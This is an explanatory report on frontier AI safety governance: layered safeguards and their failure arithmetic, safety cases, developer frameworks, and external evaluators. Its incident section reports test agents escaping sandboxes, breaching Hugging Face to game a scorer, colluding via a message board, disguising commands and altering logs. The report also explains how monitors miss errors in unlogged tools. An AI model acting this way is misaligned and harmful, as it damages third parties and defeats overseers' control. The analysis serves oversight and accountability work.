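A company chooses these protections to suit the abilities of its present model, and uses capability thresholds to strengthen them as models improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability threshold as an if-then rule. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, its safeguards must reach a stated level of strength, and if they can't, the developer should pause development or release until they do. For example, the company might decide that if a new version of the coding agent can find an unknown security flaw in a test sandbox, it will run that version only on separate machines with no network connection. It should write this decision down before it sees the result, because afterwards the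 engineers who want the new version will have a reason to call the result a fluke. Developers also have to repeat the tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three developers' policies in an early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically provided for testing during training, before release and after release.

The company should also name someone for every hour of the week who can stop the agent without asking a manager, and decide separately who may restart it. If the engineer on call has to show that an alarm is real before stopping the agent, the agent keeps running after an ambiguous alarm. The company could instead require the agent to stop unless someone can show that the alarm is false. With ten false alarms a day, it could hardly apply that rule to every alarm, but it could apply it to severe ones, such as an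 alarm about an attempt to leave the sandbox.

After a failure, the company reports the incident to the people affected, records what each safeguard did, and turns the failure into a test for the next version. An incident report can also help another company recognise an attack that it has seen only part of.

### How layers combine

Suppose the coding agent attempts an unauthorised action in 1 task in 1,000, and a monitor misses 1 attempt in 10. If the two failures are independent, the rate of completed violations is

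1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

which just reaches the company's limit. Independence here means that the monitor is no more likely to miss the errors this agent actually makes than the errors used to test it.

Layers can also greatly reduce the testing needed to support the claim. By the rule of three, showing directly that violations occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 tasks without a violation. With two layers, showing that the agent attempts violations in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 tasks without an attempt, and showing that the monitor misses at most 1 in 10 attempts takes about 30 planted attempts, if it catches them all. Each of these two tests has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing a component that is too weak, so the combined chance could approach 10 per cent. That added risk may be acceptable for a tenth of the testing, but the saving depends entirely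 on the two layers failing independently.

Now suppose the monitor can't see a fifth of the agent's errors, perhaps because they happen inside a tool that keeps no log. It misses all of those and 1 in 10 of the rest:

1/1,000 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.00028

This is about 1 in 3,600, nearly three times the limit. The 30 planted attempts would miss the problem if the testers planted them only in tools that keep logs. A random sample of 14 of the agent's own errors would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one that the monitor can't see. But an agent that errs once in 1,000 tasks takes about 14,000 tasks to make 14 errors, so checking for independence uses up much of the saving.

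The obvious repair is a second monitor. If it reads the same logs and also misses 1 in 10 of the errors it can see, the rate falls only to about 1 in 4,800. No number of such monitors can bring it below 1 in 5,000, because none of them can see the errors in the unlogged tool. A permission limit that blocks nine in ten of the unauthorised actions in that tool does more than any number of extra monitors:

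1/1,000 × (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 1/10,000

It works because it doesn't depend on the log. The monitor does, so it will add almost no protection against attackers who know about the unlogged tool. When a company adds a safeguard, it should therefore ask what could make the new and old safeguards fail together, such as a shared log, password or underlying model, or an assumption made by the team that built both.

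### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. On the same day, 26 August, METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

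OpenAI had intended the isolation to keep agents off the internet and, in most runs, away from one another. Each run had its own container (a sealed-off software environment), with separate controls on its network connections. Agents could install software through a shared internal service, so they didn't need to contact public sites directly. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that stop released models from pursuing dangerous cyber tasks.

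The protections meant to keep agents apart and offline both depended on the same shared software service. Agents used it to leave messages for one another and, after exploiting flaws in it, to reach the internet.

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Counting such runs as independent trials would be misleading, since one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others.

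The agents were trying to get a passing score, and no outsider had asked them to attack anyone. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They believed it would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to join.

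There had been warnings for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alarm did not learn of the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A security monitor flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
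| 5 July | An alarm followed the failure of the shared service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed exposed credentials and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer checking on its own data |
| 19 July | A monitor flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them with the break-in the next day |

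Monitoring worked better than the decisions that followed it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, responders had already identified the test responsible but let it continue. In July they repaired the flaw they knew about, but agents regained internet access within about a day of the tests resuming. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises OpenAI's failure to act on earlier signs. The company accepts that some of them should have prompted it to respond sooner.

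Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had caught and contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly, five days before OpenAI came forward. When the companies compared evidence, they found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI's investigators had recovered. The disclosure helped both companies work out that they were investigating the same incident, though it did not prompt OpenAI's own alarm on 19 July.

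OpenAI has since changed each layer. It now requires high-risk code to run in stronger sandboxes, and controls network access at two separate levels so that a failure in one does not open the other. It also requires monitoring of written reasoning during training and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alarms, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and is building tools to halt every test of a given type at once. It paused some training while it made these changes.

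OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that its production software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise other systems by more than a hundredfold. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI describes some of the experiments as preliminary. It also obtained the results after it knew what to look for, and monitors that can detect a past incident may miss a different one.

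Monitors also depend on accurate records. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to alter records of tool use, but that none affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. The two statements may concern different records or different attempts, but anyone relying on the new monitors would want to know which.

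METR did not assess OpenAI's repairs, which were outside the scope of its investigation, but it has since called for independent inquiries that would assess them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions for these inquiries, including which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned countermeasures would address its causes. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

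### The safety case

A company with several safeguards still needs to explain why they are enough, and a safety case is that explanation in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It contains a claim, the evidence, and an explanation of how the evidence supports the claim. A good case also lists the doubts that would defeat it, which engineers call defeaters.

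The practice comes from industries where one accident can kill many people. British rules have at various times required safety cases for nuclear sites, railways and military aircraft. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* and Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* gave the first full accounts of safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. Buhl and colleagues argue that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release, and they count training as development. OpenAI took up training in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A case written only for release would not have covered the research model in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

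Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument: that the model can't do the harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could (control), and that the model is unlikely to try (alignment). Clymer and colleagues added deference, which relies on the judgement of other AI systems once people have reason to trust them.

The coding agent clearly has the ability to delete files, so the company needs mainly a control argument. Its main claim is that one named version of the agent, with fixed tools and permissions, will complete an unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the company's tasks. A small safety case, with invented evidence, might look like this:

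| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A. The agent attempts an unauthorised action in at most 1 ordinary task in 1,000 | 3,000 tasks drawn at random from company records, with no attempt | The agent recognised the test, or its work has changed |
| B. The monitor stops at least nine in ten attempts | It stopped all 30 planted attempts | The planted attempts were easier to notice than the agent's own |
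| C. The agent and the monitor do not fail for the same reasons | The monitor uses a different model and logs the agent can't alter; permission limits cover tools without logs | Reviewers find a service, password or blind spot that affects both |
| D. Hostile web pages do not raise the rate above the limit | An attack campaign that beat nine of ten faulty agents failed against this one | Attackers find a new method |
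| E. Staff will stop the agent if the other claims prove false | Engineers halted it within ten minutes in surprise drills, including at night | An engineer explains away a severe alarm |

The argument is that an unauthorised action gets through only if the agent attempts it and the monitor misses it. Claims A, B and C together imply that this happens in ordinary work at a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Claim D extends this to attacks, and claim E is that the harm would be limited if the company is wrong.

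Laying the case out this way shows that it is weak in places. The calculated rate leaves no margin below the limit. Ten faulty agents are too few to measure an attack campaign's strength accurately. Claim C is the hardest to support, because failing to find a shared cause is poor evidence that none exists. A cautious reviewer would probably approve only a limited trial, on projects where staff can reverse any change. The case would lapse when the company changed the model, added a tool or gave the agent a new password.

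The main criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and urged engineers to look instead for ways a system could be unsafe. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Contractors completed it not long before a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that people had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years.

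Defenders can reply that people have this bias whether or not they write their reasoning down, and that a written argument gives critics something definite to attack. Some newer methods, such as Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, also require authors to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and answer them. This reply is convincing if the reviewers gain nothing from approval and have the power to refuse it. Without such reviewers, the developer also chooses which doubts to raise, and can pick ones it knows how to answer. A company could reduce the problem by having an engineer outside the project write the case that the agent is unsafe, and giving both cases to whoever decides.

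### How developers' safety frameworks scored

AI developers set out their capability thresholds and stopping rules in published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent. Cohere scored lowest, with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices in the 12 frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of their shortfall with practices that already exist.

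The frameworks were strongest on who decides whether to proceed with a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50 per cent. They were much weaker on what should inform the decision. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. None proved that its safeguards were sufficient for its own thresholds, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 per cent.

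These scores measure written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they promise. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. The Hugging Face incident suggests a similar gap between commitments and practice. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for its safety advisory committee, but on-call staff gave the advice to keep the test running on 27 June. The grading also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Other graders look at different evidence, so their rankings differ. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but well behind it in AI Lab Watch's ratings.

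Comparing versions of one company's framework may be more informative than comparing different companies' frameworks. Google DeepMind defined one threshold partly by whether a model could double the pace of AI progress, then replaced that figure with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI removed specific thresholds from its draft, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the removed thresholds. Without a figure, outsiders can't easily tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

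The wording of a developer's safety framework can have legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to Californian and European rules, applies to released models and to some internal use, where the risk is that a model will get around oversight.

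Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, but the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and turned some planned safeguards, including a demanding standard for protecting models from theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. It did not lower the safeguards already in place. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since a company that pauses alone might fall behind without making the world safer.

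In return, version 3.0 added Risk Reports, which assess overall risk more fully than the documents published with each model, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of the company's safety goals. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally. Later amendments restored a little of what critics wanted back. Version 3.1 states that Anthropic remains free to pause. Anthropic says that version 3.2 lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, keeps the reports and the roadmap.

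A company can reasonably argue for dropping a promise it expects to break under pressure, since people might rely on it. But freedom to pause is much weaker than a commitment to pause, because any company already has that freedom. Customers may learn more from a Risk Report than from the old policy about how dangerous a model is, but less about what Anthropic would do if the danger were too great.

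## Checks by people outside the company

The developer that writes a safety case also chooses the tests behind it, sets the passing score and decides which results to publish. It may do all this honestly, but a customer can't easily tell whether it did.

A passed safety test is weaker evidence when the seller chooses which results to publish. Suppose a coding agent has a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe, and that an unsafe agent has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one safety test, while a safe agent has a 90 per cent chance. If the seller runs one test and publishes the result whatever it is, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, and lowers the chance that the agent is unsafe to 18 per cent. If the seller instead runs five independent tests and publishes only a pass, an unsafe agent passes at least one with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent, and a safe agent almost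 certainly does. The ratio is then 0.67, and the chance that the agent is unsafe falls only to 40 per cent. Someone who saw all five results, and found one pass and four failures, would be nearly certain that the agent was unsafe.

A developer's own tests are more convincing when the result is bad for the developer. For example, OpenAI had little to gain from reporting that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research. When the result is good, customers need someone outside the company to check it.

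### What each level of access can show

How much an outsider can confirm depends on what the developer lets them see.

| Level of access | What the outsider gets | Claims it can help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product that customers use | Whether the released system fails in a particular way, or resists a particular attack |
| Pre-release access | A nearly finished model, sometimes without its safeguards | What the model can do, and how well its safeguards work, before customers get it |
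| Internal documents and checkpoints | Training data, test records, monitoring logs, and copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints) | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and whether monitors cover the model's use inside the company |
| Embedded staff | A place inside the company, with access close to that of employees | Whether the company does in practice what its safety documents describe |

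The company buying the coding agent has access only to the public interface. This is enough to test the seller's main claim about the agent, and the company has one advantage over a professional evaluator: it can run the tests on its own projects, with its own permissions. But it can't find out whether the seller trained the agent on the tests it advertises.

METR (2026) received the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning for its June evaluation. Its staff worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. Readers therefore can't tell whether METR would otherwise have written more.

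Early access can also help outside testers attack the finished product. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used early access to learn how OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent worked, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI's experts later found two new flaws in the released system. They first thought that an attacker couldn't use the flaws, but then built a combined attack that succeeded about half the time.

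A pre-release test may still miss the version customers get. After OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards to fix a problem, UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI said its own external red teams had confirmed that the fix worked, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that this left the public relying on OpenAI's word.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, gives three broader reasons why testing the finished model isn't enough: a model can do serious harm inside the company developing it long before release, many risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

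Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which records its pre-release work, shows how modest the conclusions of outside checks can be. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. This finding is useful to a developer replacing one model with the next, but a series of such comparisons could miss a slow rise in risk, because each model might be only slightly worse than the last.

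Checkpoints and training records can show how a behaviour developed. A post in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* proposes that outsiders examine them, along with the rewards a model received and the developer's response to warning signs. Suppose the coding agent began deleting log entries halfway through training, but the finished version doesn't seem to. The records might show whether it stopped or learned to hide the deletions better.

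METR has also assessed whole companies instead of single models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside a company had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how staff used the models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as agents running without human knowledge or permission. Testing public products alone could not have supported that conclusion. METR also had better publication terms than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies could approve which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier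 Risk Report*.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for what it calls the first phase of embedded assessments. thezvi quotes the terms of the agreements at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Time and freedom | Main limit |
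|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Agreed models, periods and questions only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its results) | METR sets its own priorities within that run | One training run; a broader study of OpenAI's monitors awaits agreement |
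| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers work inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own tools | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's assessment is the most fully described. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines its subject as attempts by models to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. The team will assess four claims:

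- Training did not give models an incentive to attempt subversion.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence could refute any of these, but the third depends heavily on the fourth. If subversive reasoning would escape notice, finding no attempts in OpenAI's records is weak evidence that there were none. A model trained to attempt subversion would be a useful positive control.

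According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo will be able to examine relevant code, training data and records of some training runs, and to query checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

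Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but again not just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. It can publish what its team learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

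That right to describe what is missing improves on an arrangement from the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

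Payment also differs between assessors. METR accepts no payment for this kind of work, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to models and free use of them. One developer told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had paid some private consultants, but that the payment didn't depend on their findings.

### Does this amount to employee-level access?

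On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. Critics say the November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In the same report, republished by WXPR as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), former employee Tomek Korbak calls the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has since fired him and two other safety researchers, so he may have a grievance, but he also knows better than most people what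 such investigators need.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares the terms with METR's request in October, which was ideally for the same access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR proposed. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

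OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and aimed at the most important safety claims.

The critics are right about the wording of the pledge, since an employee doesn't need the company's permission for each new conversation with a colleague. The Hugging Face incident shows most clearly why this matters in practice. One team saw the message board early, but the news did not reach the leaders who handled the July alarm. An assessor who could read internal messages and talk freely to staff might have made the connection, while one restricted to an agreed model or training run could easily have missed it.

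OpenAI has a legitimate reason for some limits. Reuters reported in October that AI companies feared evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Evaluators are also targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, the company addressed this risk by having staff accompany the evaluators, who used OpenAI's own devices and never took them off the premises. Such rules help protect secrets without restricting what an assessor may ask. A list of approved employees does restrict the questions, so it needs a stronger justification.

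### How Anthropic's arrangements compare

Anthropic has also let METR work inside the company, in an exercise similar to the summer one at OpenAI. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's more distinctive practice is to have outsiders review its written account of risk. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings (20 October) and on automated research (5 November). It had published similar reviews of earlier Anthropic reports since October 2025. Unlike a test score, a published review shows readers where a competent outsider disagrees with the company's reasoning. But a reviewer who works mainly from the company's report may miss what the company left out, which an embedded evaluator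 has some chance of finding. The two methods would work well together, especially if the reviewer could ask the embedded evaluator to check doubtful claims.

### What is compulsory and what is voluntary

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

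Article 55 doesn't require testers to come from outside the company. Developers that follow the voluntary code of practice accompanying the law must use independent evaluators, with exceptions, including one for developers that have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

In the United States, states are introducing compulsory audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. California has also sued OpenAI, and its attorney general says the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which an invited assessor can't do, but it is usually filed after the damage has been done.

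President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. That may well be true, but the accord doesn't define employee-level access, so complying with it wouldn't show whether OpenAI has kept its stronger promise of 12 September.

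In June, OpenAI also proposed compulsory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release, but without giving regulators the power to decide whether a company may release them, according to CSO Online (2026).

UK AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Its access depends on companies' consent, as does CAISI's under the agreements OpenAI described in 2025. A government institute can still be a demanding tester, and developers benefit from its expertise. But if a developer gives it too little time, or a version that differs from the final one, the institute can do little except complain.

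### Independence, skill and standards

A common worry about auditors is that the companies they audit pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues provided good experimental evidence on this in a two-year trial with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Under the usual system, where factories chose and paid their auditors, the auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

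The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much payment alone mattered. It does suggest that refusing payment, as METR does, solves only part of the problem. An unpaid assessor still depends on the company for access and may fear losing it after a harsh report. METR is better protected than most because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Goodfire is in a more awkward position. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's main task at OpenAI is to help the company's own researchers, which is closer to consulting than to auditing.

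Few auditors are qualified to replace one that has been compromised. METR, Apollo and Redwood appear repeatedly in the assessments of the largest developers. Even they are short of time. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. If a new law required every large developer to hire an auditor next year, some would probably hire people who had never tested a frontier model.

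Assessors also lack an agreed standard to apply. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) in May, hoping its recommendations would inform standards that were still emerging. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) followed in September, and Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point. Until there is a standard, each company negotiates the scope of its own assessments, and two favourable reports may rest on very different amounts of work. If a standard is written too early, however, developers might satisfy a fixed list of tests while the important risks change. It is probably safest to standardise the terms of the work first, such as the minimum access, the right to disclose redactions, and a record of what the assessor asked for and did not get.

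### The comparison with auditors and bank supervisors

Apollo bases many of its principles on auditing in other industries. Financial audit is the obvious model, and it shows that outsiders can do useful work while the company pays them. But listed companies must be audited, accounting standards define correct accounts, and regulators inspect the auditors. Even so, the system has failed badly. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Enron, an energy company, collapsed the following year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms.

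Accounts also mostly describe past events. Someone assessing an AI model has to judge how it will behave in situations nobody has yet seen, so even an excellent assessor with a clear standard couldn't give the same assurance.

Bank supervision is closer to what embedded evaluators are meant to do. In the United States, examiners work inside the largest banks year-round. They have a legal right to see records and question staff, and they can order a bank to change its conduct. Some supervisors are also funded by fees from the banks, but a bank can't choose its examiner or dismiss a strict one. Access and authority still don't guarantee that supervision works. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

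Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, and the public can tolerate this because the examiners can act on what they find. Apollo and METR can't order OpenAI to stop a training run or delay a release. Their influence depends largely on what they can publish, so each redaction weakens them more than it would weaken a bank examiner.

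## Why safety research is said to need to keep pace, and how fast that would be

After a company has tested the coding agent, added safeguards and brought in outside assessors, it may have to start again because the developer has released a more capable model. Each round takes weeks or months. If new models arrive faster than people can check and secure them, the company will eventually rely on one that nobody has properly examined. Many researchers, and lately some governments and heads of AI companies, argue more broadly that safety research has to keep up with what AI systems can do.

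### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. More capable systems can do more harm when they fail.
2. Methods that keep today's systems safe may not work on more capable ones.
3. Finding, testing and installing new methods takes time.
4. So if capability grows faster than safety methods improve, the risk rises.

A more capable coding agent may well overstep less often than the old one, but each overstep can do more damage because the company will probably give it longer tasks, more passwords and less supervision. Greater ability can also be dangerous without extra access. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face in July only because they were good at finding flaws in software, and a weaker model with the same tendency to ignore boundaries would have failed.

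Some safety methods carry over to more capable models better than others. Withholding the payroll password works against a clever agent as well as a stupid one, until the agent can find a flaw that lets it in without a password. Tests carry over less well, because better models recognise more of them as tests. According to Inc. Russia, UK AISI has warned that AI systems may come to write more code and run more experiments than human reviewers can check. Companies would then have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems missed could affect the next generation of models.

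AI might speed up safety research too, which would weaken the premise that such research takes time. Models can already write test cases and read transcripts. But AI can't shorten the time spent observing real use, and GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks described as safety research than on matched tasks described as capabilities work. Safety researchers may therefore get less help from AI than the people building the next model do.

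The conclusion is conditional and leaves open whether capability is outrunning safety. It also depends on the assumption that people put new systems to use about as fast as developers build them.

### From Bostrom to the AI Security Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought the world probably couldn't stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons to exist before many countries could build the weapons.

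This is harder to apply to AI because one technique can serve both purposes. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers made them less harmful, but it also made them much more useful and so helped the whole industry grow.

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of publications on AI concerned safety. That is good evidence of neglect, but the argument doesn't show why the share should be a third rather than a tenth or a half. Its premises are about the results of safety research, and a budget share measures only the effort put into it.

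Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025) made the argument depend less on research alone. He distinguishes three abilities a society needs. Safety progress lets people build more capable systems safely, risk evaluation shows how dangerous a further step would be, and capability restraint lets people hold back when the danger is too great. Strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. If safety research on the coding agent goes slowly, its developer can still avoid extra risk by delaying the next model, provided its evaluations are good enough to show that a delay is needed.

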